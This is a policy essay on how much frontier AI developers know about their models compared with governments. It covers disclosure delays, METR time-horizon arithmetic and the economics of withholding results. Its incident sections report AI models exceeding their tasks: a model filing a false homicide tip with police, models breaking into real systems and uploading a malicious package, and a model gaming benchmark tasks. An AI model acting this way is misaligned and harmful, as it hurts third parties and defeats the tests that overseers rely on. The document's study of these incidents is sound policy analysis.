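# Information gaps between frontier AI developers and governments, and how institutions can close them

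## Who knows what about frontier AI, and who needs to know

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the AI company gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It also reports that, in the company's tests, the model could independently find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was still trying to get access to the model on 15 July, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

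The information gap is the difference between what developers know about their models and what public institutions know and understand about them. Developers are companies that train frontier AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those not yet released. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and search code for security holes, so a single finding about it may matter to both a defence ministry and a bank supervisor. The lag is the time between a developer learning something and a public institution being able to act on it.

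The Fed did know that Mythos existed. In April its then chairman, Jerome Powell, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest US banks. RTÉ reported that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were preparing their defences. Anthropic said that month that it had also been discussing the model with US officials, including staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. So one arm of the government was talking to the developer while another was warning banks about a model it could not run. Different parts of a government rarely have the same information, and recognizing this makes most of the problems with the information gap easier to see.

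### From training to release

Anthropic's account of Mythos lets outsiders follow what a developer learns and roughly when. It covers one model from one company, and other developers may order the steps differently.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic pretrained Mythos on public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. The developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, at different points in training. Anthropic also makes a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which is useful for finding out the full extent of what the model can do. Training gives the developer an early but rough idea of the model's capabilities. Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos was likely to have very strong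 general capabilities.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos to hold a 24-hour review before this stage, which it had not done for earlier models. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Daily use reveals problems that planned tests miss. Anthropic says it found problems in its own safety processes after staff had begun using the model, and it describes several troubling actions by early internal versions.

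Evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves, overlaps with internal use. Anthropic tested, among other things, whether Mythos would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, how well it could attack computer systems, how much AI research it could do unaided, and whether it hid wrongdoing. The company also gave the model to outside groups, some of them government organisations, to test for cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Pre-release access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it, often gives governments their first chance to check a developer's findings first-hand.

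So far, developers have mostly decided how to release their models. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos generally available and would offer it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. About 50 organisations had access then. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require the restriction. The company judged the model too useful to attackers and chose who would receive it. As a result, a large bank could have access to Mythos while the central bank overseeing that bank did not.

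Developers keep learning after release because they can see how people use and misuse their products. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI companies hold intelligence about attackers that security agencies would want. It gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI monitoring attack activity together.

Developers' own knowledge is also incomplete. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that companies scale up their models, watch what emerges and adjust, so they too are still finding out where the technology is going. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Mythos could not yet speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but held that view "with less confidence than for any prior model". A government that knew everything the developer knows would still face this uncertainty.

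Governments also know more than developers about some hazards. CSET reports that CAISI and the US national laboratories have used classified data to work out what chemical and biological risks frontier models pose, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company without security clearances needs the government's help to fully judge how close its model comes to a weapons secret, so the government has to share some information with developers.

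### Four things a government may lack

The claim that governments don't understand AI combines several different shortages. Four are worth separating, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

- A government may lack access to the model, meaning the ability to run it and put its own questions to it. Access comes in degrees. An agency that can use only the finished product, with its safeguards on, learns what an ordinary customer could get out of it. To learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, it would need something closer to the "helpful only" version.
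- It may lack facts about the model that testing cannot supply: how the developer trained it, what went wrong during internal deployment, who already has it, how well the company guards it. CSET lists what policymakers need to understand as how companies intend their models to behave, how far the models live up to that, what they are capable of, and how the companies are preparing for risks to national security. Most of this sits in company records.
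- It may lack staff who can interpret the facts. Anthropic's document on Mythos runs to more than 240 pages and includes trials of whether the model helps people with virology protocols, experiments on its internal workings, and tests for whether it deliberately underperforms. Anthropic published all of that on the day it announced the model. A ministry with no biologist or machine-learning engineer to read it would have been little better off.
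- It may lack a route from interpretation to a decision. Somebody in a testing laboratory may understand perfectly well that a new model is much better at breaking into networks, and this achieves nothing until it reaches an official with the authority to do something. CSET imagines a body such as CAISI receiving a report like that and passing it to the Department of Homeland Security.

In April 2026, the Fed had some facts and could call the heads of the banks to a meeting, but it did not have the model. A legislature that receives a long and candid company report may have plenty of facts but nobody to read them.

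The main remedies correspond only roughly to these shortages. An access agreement is a voluntary arrangement under which a developer gives a government models or information, so it can supply the first two. A reporting duty, which legally obliges a developer to tell a government or the public specified facts, supplies only facts. A testing institute is a government body with its own technical staff that evaluates frontier models. Examples are CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Testing institutes supply interpreters, who are of limited use without models to test. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. This arrangement can yield facts that no questionnaire would, but it also risks regulatory capture, the tendency of an overseer to adopt the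 interests or outlook of those it oversees. Capture can also arise without an embedded assessor, if a government has to rely on a developer's staff to explain the developer's results.

These arrangements do least to address the shortage of routes for information to reach decision-makers in government. A developer can hand over a model or a report, but it can't reorganise a government so that the right minister sees the result in time.

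### Which public bodies need the knowledge

Security agencies need to know what a model would add to an attacker's abilities and how well the developer protects it. Both matter to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. CSET wants the NSA and CAISI to explore how companies could protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from foreign states. Anyone who copies the weights can run and adapt the model. That level of protection could take years to develop, so an agency that learns of a dangerous capability only when the model is finished is too late to help secure it. The Department of Homeland Security's job is to prepare for emergencies that begin with an AI system and spread to power, transport or hospitals, so it needs to know which failures are plausible.

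Regulators need technical knowledge about AI models both to impose restrictions and to lift them. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to comply with a US export control directive that cited national security. The Commerce Department then let the company restore Mythos to selected "trusted partners", and the government later dropped the controls entirely. Each step depended on what the models could do, who was using them, and whether other available models could do the same.

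Legislatures decide whether to write rules at all, and how much money the testing institutes get. They learn a good deal from hearings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Between the Congress that sat in 2017 and the one that convened in 2025, industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% to 37%. The share from government fell from 35% to 10%, and the academic share from 26% to 15%. Company witnesses may well be the best informed people available. They also have a stake in the outcome, and the witnesses best placed to contradict them on technical points now make up a smaller part of the panel. (A mixed group that includes nonprofits grew too, to 38%, but its members have no automatic view inside a developer.)

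Finance ministries have their own systems to defend. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* reported that the Treasury wanted the model to look for vulnerabilities it might exploit. Finance ministries also have to judge how AI will affect growth, tax revenue and borrowing, and a realistic idea of what the next models can do would help them a lot.

Financial authorities are central banks, financial supervisors and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among major economies. Supervisors need to know what kind of attack banks should be able to withstand. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a 1 May speech covered by GARP, an association of risk managers, that Mythos speeds up the detection of security flaws, which helps intruders as much as banks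 that want to fix them. She said the Fed would keep considering how to supervise banks as it learned more. Two and a half months later, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that the Fed does not take part in deciding who gets access.

### Why the state starts from outside

Governments have managed dangerous technologies before, but often from a better starting position. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology. The officials who had to decide about the bomb therefore employed the people who understood it.

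The early internet also grew out of a public programme. In 1969, the Defense Department's ARPANET linked four university computers. According to Kim, the department's research agency set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, universities built the technical foundations, and private firms worked within a framework the state had designed. Those protocols stayed in place when commerce took over in the early 1990s, and the state kept some control over how the network functioned.

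Frontier AI developed in a different order. Kim argues that private capital held back from the early internet because nobody could see the profit in it. The commercial promise of machine learning, she argues, was visible early, and a few technology firms already had the data and engineers, and eventually had the computing power too. She cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. Egan and colleagues report that the United States houses about 74% of the world's AI computing power, and that the private sector owns almost 94% of the American share. A government in this position has no laboratory director of its own to ask, so it has to ask a company.

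The contrast is fair but can be overstated. Washington did pay for AI research, including $15.9 billion in grants between 2013 and 2024 by Stanford HAI's count, but it did not build the frontier models. A state can also govern a technology it never owned. Kim's example is genetically modified crops, for which governments ran no rival research programmes but decided who had to demonstrate safety, and how, before a product reached farms and food. That approach is hard to apply to frontier AI because of timing. A rule that applies when a product enters the market would have covered Mythos in April at the earliest, after the company had used it internally for six weeks.

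Spending figures show how far apart AI developers and governments now are. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the capital spending of five companies in 2026 at up to $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. The other three gave upper limits of $205 billion for Alphabet, $145 billion for Meta, and $88 billion for SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. The total is therefore the top of a range, and it includes some spending unrelated to AI.

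Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in US federal AI contracts, grants and similar awards from 2013 to 2024, including roughly $5.9 billion in 2024. Private US investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, nearly fifty times the 2024 public figure. These figures cover different years, and the public count leaves out what agencies spend on their own staff. But even if the true public figure were four times as high, private investment would still be about twelve times as large. China is a partial exception, since Stanford HAI reports an estimate that state guidance funds there put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

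A government does not need to match any of this to know what the models can do, because evaluating a model costs far less than building one. The more relevant figure is what the government spends on its evaluators. Congress last appropriated $1.85 billion for CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which lawmakers asked for full funding of the agency's AI work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives CAISI's baseline as $11 million and sets out a plan to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, which Congress would have to approve.

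## How long the delays are and how to measure them

More money for evaluators would shorten only part of the lag, because testing is one of several steps between a developer's discovery and a government's decision. The lag is roughly the sum of five delays:

- **Disclosure:** from the day the developer learns something to the day it tells a government or the public.
- **Access:** from then until an outside body can run the model, or read the records it needs to check what the developer said.
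- **Analysis:** the time that body takes to run tests and work out what the results mean.
- **Routing:** from the finished analysis to an official with the power to act on it.
- **Decision:** from that official's desk to a decision, including a decision to do nothing.

Adding up the delays assumes they happen one after another. They sometimes overlap, for example when a testing institute with pre-release access starts work before the developer has finished its own tests, which makes the total shorter than the sum. The sum also leaves out the time a company takes to notice what its own model has done, which was the longest part of the delay in two of the best-documented cases of 2026.

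Measuring all five delays for a single finding takes six dates. None of the public cases below has all six.

### What a lag costs

Suppose a measure of capability starts at C and doubles every d months. After t months, it is C × 2^(t/d). An institution with a lag of L months acts on the value from L months earlier, C × 2^((t−L)/d). The current value is therefore 2^(L/d) times the one the institution is acting on.

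The multiple does not depend on t, so an institution with a constant lag stays the same multiple behind for as long as the doubling time is constant. If the doubling time shrinks, the multiple grows, even if the lag stays the same.

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Its latest fit, for the period since 2023, gives a doubling time of about 129 days, or a little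 over 4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Doubling time | Factor behind with a 6-month lag | Factor behind with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025 trend) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 158 days | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 129 days (latest fit) | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 104 days | 3.4 | 11.4 |

An institution that took 12 months under the old trend would now have to take only a little over 7 months to avoid falling further behind. At the latest rate, each extra month of delay multiplies the shortfall by about 1.18, whichever of the five delays it comes from. Getting a finished report to the right office a month sooner therefore reduces the shortfall as much as finishing the testing a month sooner, and it probably costs much less.

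Metavert also lists estimates for individual models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 2026, had one of about 17.4 hours. By April, an official relying on a November briefing would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, although the Mythos estimate is so uncertain (8.5 to 55 hours) that the true factor could be much lower or higher.

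The formula assumes that the institution acts on an old snapshot. Officials who know the trend can project it forward, which should offset some of the delay. But people who follow these numbers closely can also be surprised by how fast they rise. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. The estimate for Mythos passed that lower figure with eight months of the year left.

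### What task length leaves out

A 17-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and it does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in two working days. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and success that is harder to define. The human times come from skilled people new to the problem, so they are closer to a freelancer's hours than an experienced employee's. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though they started from very different levels. The multiples in the table may therefore apply to other kinds of work better than the hours do.

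A 50% success rate is also a low standard of reliability. At 80% success, the early Mythos manages tasks of about 3.1 hours. The 50% and 80% trends are very similar, though, so the effect of a lag is about the same by either measure.

A more serious problem is that the test can no longer reliably measure the best models. Metavert notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. As of its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also exploited flaws in the tasks so often that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR declined to treat any of these figures as robust. The 129-day estimate therefore rests on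 models no newer than Mythos Preview, so its data are already months old.

Task length also doesn't measure danger. It doesn't directly show whether a model could help make a pathogen or would ignore its instructions, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as hazardous. Some capabilities matter because they pass a threshold. For example, a model either can or can't break into a particular bank's network, and a two-month delay around the time a model first can might matter more to that bank than a year's delay at another time.

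The formula also ignores the fact that some decisions have a deadline. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He adds that governments may be unable to tell when they are close to a point of no return. If he is right, an average lag that looks tolerable could still be too long for governments to act before such a release.

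### From internal use to outside measurement

Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks before it was announced, which gives a firm figure for how long a leading model can be in use before the public hears of it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a similar pattern, with an early version in cybersecurity tests in January and a release in February. When a developer doesn't say when internal use began, outsiders know only the release date.

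They can still make an estimate. In a report covering mid-February to mid-March 2026, which Metavert summarises, METR put the best public models at a horizon of about 12 hours and judged that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. Rearranging the formula (L = d × log₂ of the ratio) gives a lead of at least 54 days. The 80% horizons were about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones, which implies a lead of four to six months. These estimates are so uncertain that they show little more than that the lead is a matter of months. They also measure a lead in capability, which may differ from the time any one model spent inside a company.

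Outside analysis adds further delay. METR says an evaluation usually needs at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation could in theory finish in about a day, but staff first have to set up access and work out how to get the model's best performance. Afterwards, several people check suspicious runs for cheating. Tasks or equipment also often break during the process.

METR's log of updates shows how long the public waited for results. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, the same month the model was released. Results for Mythos Preview appeared 31 days after its announcement, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared on 15 April, at least 46 days after its February release. METR listed no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it says its capacity is limited. So even a specialist group that does little else can take weeks to publish results, and it skips some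 models.

### Incidents that the developer noticed late

Governments need to know when a model has done something it shouldn't have, as well as what it is capable of. The dates for these incidents are more precise than the dates for capabilities.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's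 records, marked as spam, which nobody had forwarded to them.

Most of the 81 days seem to have passed before Anthropic knew about the incident. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after the submission. If so, the disclosure delay was at most 19 days. The tip had been in the website's records since July, but the police could not have known that an AI model had written it, even by running the model themselves. They needed someone at Anthropic to search the company's logs and call them.

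The harm was slight, and Haiku is not one of Anthropic's most capable models. The case is useful mainly because the start and end of the delay are both dated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some involving federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, but it withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request. Outsiders have much less information to work out how long those agencies waited to be notified.

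A January incident went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In one case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

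Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The scan missed the fourth case, from January, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and Anthropic published it on 9 September. The evidence had been in the company's files for at least six months, and an outside request helped lead staff to it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

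Information can also start with the government. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, 80 days later. Anthropic may have reached its conclusions well before publishing them, so 80 days is an upper limit on the time between AISI's report and Anthropic's analysis.

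All of these dates concern Anthropic's models, and most come from Anthropic. This makes the company easy to criticise for slowness, whereas nobody could measure the delays of a developer that disclosed nothing. Anthropic is not the only company with such incidents. Fortune mentions that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September.

### Yearly reports and laws

Reporting at fixed intervals adds a delay. If findings turn up at random times, the average wait for the next report is half the interval, not counting the time it takes to write the report. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the average wait would be between six weeks and three months.

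The delay for the International AI Safety Report, which appears yearly, is six months. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2.7 in that time. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* says that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, with contributions from more than 100 independent experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated contributors. The report can give countries without their own testing institute an account of the evidence that no single company or government wrote, but with so many contributors it can't serve as a timely warning.

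Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may expose people to harm if they act too slowly, or write bad rules if they act without enough technical understanding. A shorter lag eases the dilemma because officials get the same evidence sooner. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, since some of the evidence doesn't exist yet, even inside the companies.

Legislation takes even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force 39 months later, in August 2024. On METR's older trend, in which task length doubles every 7 months, task length grows nearly fiftyfold in that time. The comparison is a little unfair, because legislators added rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. But many of the law's duties began later, so the full delay was longer than 39 months.

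### Are governments "years behind"?

People often say so, and for binding law it is about right. As a description of what the best-informed officials know, it is wrong.

Metavert puts the time horizon of the best models in early 2024 at roughly 4 minutes, so a government two years behind in April 2026 would have been planning for AI that could handle a few minutes' work. Yet the Treasury and the Fed met with the bank heads about Mythos that same month, at most 65 days after internal use began and at most 23 days after the announcement. Officials acted on the model this soon even though they may not have understood it well.

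Access took longer. By mid-July the Fed had been waiting 99 days since the announcement and still did not have access, so 99 days is a minimum. Averages of such delays need to include unfinished cases, because leaving them out makes governments look quicker than they are. Findings that no developer has ever disclosed are missing altogether, which also makes the average too low.

Some of the five delays are better documented than others. For incidents, publication dates and notices to affected agencies establish some disclosure delays fairly well. Disclosure delays are harder to measure for capabilities, because no public date marks when Anthropic's staff understood what Mythos could do to other people's software. METR's log gives a fair idea of how long analysis takes. Routing delays have to be inferred almost entirely, since the public sees a company's report and later an official's action,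 but rarely the date on which one office passed a memo to another. The time a decision takes is visible for laws and for a few emergencies, such as the bank meeting.

An agency's understanding is harder to date than any of these. Slow hiring could leave an agency well over a year behind in understanding the information it has already received. Many ministries may be "years behind" in this sense, but the dated cases can't confirm it.

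## Why developers disclose less than they know

Developers decide when to disclose most of their findings, and many findings never leave the company. Leading AI companies used to be much more open, and the change since 2020 gives a good idea of what they now gain by withholding information.

### The decline in publication

The AI industry has dropped its norm of publishing technical details, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute cites two examples of the earlier practice. In 2020, OpenAI published details of the architecture, training method and data of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. In 2022, Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to its architecture, its data and the computing power used to train it. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee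 that companies published most of their research until perhaps five years ago, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said researchers therefore shared an understanding of how the most advanced systems worked and could audit them better.

Commercial success seems to have ended the tech industry's open publishing of AI research. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that big technology firms had spent a decade recruiting academics by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT set off a race to sell AI, the top AI firms asked employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

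Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Models that anyone can download have become less open too. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

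*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the broadest measure of what companies make public, scores them out of 100. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which revised many of its questions in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the more open firms, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does.

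Many AI companies also publish few scientific papers. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team studied all 317 private AI companies that have been worth more than $1 billion and found that over half had never taken the leading role in a paper or preprint (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, in Chinese). OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of the citations, yet only 8 of its roughly 4,500 staff had five or more qualifying papers. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their work, so it understates how much they disclose. It is better evidence that few outsiders review the work before it appears.

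### What developers publish and what they leave out

Developers still publish a good deal about risk. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to report tests of their models' capabilities and potential harms, but disclose much less about how they ran those tests. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. Disclosure also varies widely between companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

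Companies also say little about what happens after release, although they hold the usage logs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on the period before deployment.

The largest omissions concern internal deployment, especially the use of models to do AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. Anthropic has published some evidence of progress, including a comparison in which its models far outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. But the Institute for Progress points out that most of the crucial information stays inside the companies. Outsiders don't know how the best internal models compare with the public ones, how much computing power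 goes to AI-designed experiments, or how often a person checks the work.

Outsiders therefore can't settle whether automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models started a new, steeper trend, but as of August 2026, benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Some of what the public learns comes from leaks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. A government that relied only on official publications would have missed those warnings.

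### Reasons to hold back

Trade secrets matter more in AI than in some other research industries because patents protect so little. Nur Ahmed, a researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can publish a discovery and still own it, while AI companies gain little from disclosing a technical advance (许). The usual example is Google, which in 2017 published the architecture that today's language models are built on. It patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid for it. Secrecy about technical advances can extend to safety findings, because explaining a model's misbehavior well often requires describing how the company trained it. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets.

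Even a vague statement can hurt a developer by helping its competitors. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* distinguishes between good news that concerns only one firm and good news that also encourages its rivals. A developer that announces a large lead may discourage competitors. But if it reveals that a certain training method keeps improving with more computing power, it tells every competitor where to invest, even if it keeps the details secret.

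The risk of **leaks and theft** gives developers a reason to limit who has sensitive information, including inside government, because each additional agency with a copy of a file is another place to steal it from. The Institute for Progress expects model weights and research results to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as companies automate their research.

**Legal liability** probably explains much of the silence about training data, which Wan and colleagues found to be one of the subjects companies were most opaque about. Much of that data is under copyright, and a list of sources would help copyright holders sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Incident reports carry a similar risk because they can show that a company knew about a danger. But a company can also be sued for staying silent if it knew of a danger and failed to warn the people affected.

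A company's **reputation** suffers when it reports something its competitors keep to themselves. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on government control of AI, Leicht observes that the worst risks seem to come from the most safety-conscious organisations. He thinks this is temporary and happens because those organisations currently have the most dangerous models. Until others catch up, a casual reader of the news could easily conclude that the companies that publish the most incidents are the most careless.

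Officials are part of this audience, and they can act against a company. Leicht describes the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 as an overreaction by a US administration that didn't feel included. He says developers now go along with official requests partly because they fear what the government would do otherwise. That fear gives developers a reason to brief officials privately and early, but it also makes them wary of publishing anything that might alarm those officials.

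**Incomplete understanding** leads to unintentional gaps, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took months to find some of the break-ins by its own models. Its ignorance was genuine, but outsiders couldn't have distinguished it from a decision to stay silent about a known incident.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for companies deciding what to tell investors. Suppose a developer has tested a model and the result is between 0 (alarming) and 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely. The developer can show the government the result or keep silent, but can't fake it. It wants the government's estimate of the result to be as high as possible, and the government knows this.

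If every developer kept silent, the government would assume the average, 0.5. Any developer with a result above 0.5 would then gain by disclosing it. Once they do, silence implies a result below 0.5, and the government's estimate falls to 0.25. Now developers between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by disclosing. The estimate drops to 0.125, more developers disclose, and this continues until only a developer with a result of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

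The same argument applies to any threshold T. If developers hide every result below T, the government's estimate after silence is T/2. A developer with a result just under T will disclose it, because the government would then credit it with almost T instead. The threshold therefore can't stay where it is unless T is 0. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. If unravelling worked for frontier AI, governments would hardly need reporting duties.

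### Two ways to keep a bad result hidden

Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. Let the cost be 0.2, on the same scale as the result. It could stand for a lost trade secret or a higher risk of being sued. A developer now discloses only if its result minus 0.2 is at least as high as the government's estimate after silence. At the threshold the two are equal:

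T − 0.2 = T/2, so T = 0.4

Suppose disclosure has a cost of 0.2 and results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developers then withhold results below 0.4, and the government's estimate of a withheld result is 0.2. A developer with a result of 0.35 would be left with 0.15 after the cost of disclosing, so it prefers to say nothing. The threshold is always twice the cost, so nobody discloses when the cost is 0.5 or more.

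Ronald Dye found another way in 1985, in which disclosure costs nothing but the government can't be sure that the developer has anything to disclose. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, and a developer that didn't run it can't prove that. Silence then has two possible explanations:

- The developer never ran the test. This has a probability of 0.5, and the government's best guess is the average, 0.5.
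- The developer ran the test and hid a result below T. This has a probability of 0.5 × T, and the average hidden result is T/2.

Weighting each guess by its probability gives the government's estimate after silence:

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5T) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

A developer at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

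The two problems can occur together. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines them, and with the same numbers the threshold is about 0.63.

| Situation | Results that stay hidden | Government's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, test certainly run | None above 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 0.2 | Below 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% chance that the test was run | Below 0.41 | 0.41 |
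| Both | Below 0.63 | 0.43 |

The cost of disclosure and the government's doubt that the test was run lead developers to hide almost the same results, but the doubt helps a developer with a very bad result more. If a developer stays silent about a result of 0.05, the government's estimate is 0.20 with the cost and 0.41 with the doubt. If p is the probability that nobody ran the test, developers withhold results below √p / (1 + √p). Even when the government is 90% sure that the developer ran the test, results below about 0.24 stay hidden.

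In both cases the government's estimates are right on average, but it can no longer tell a slightly worrying result from a disastrous one, which is the distinction it most needs.

Smith suggests that costs explain silence better when a company clearly has the information, and that Dye's version fits when outsiders can't tell whether it does. Both apply to frontier AI. Outsiders can be sure that Google knows how many parameters its models have, so its silence must come from the cost of disclosing. It is much harder for them to know whether a company has searched its logs for break-ins. A confidential channel or legal protection would lower the cost of disclosure but would not reduce this doubt. A public list of the tests a company has run would reduce it, even if the company kept the results private.

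### Where real developers depart from the model

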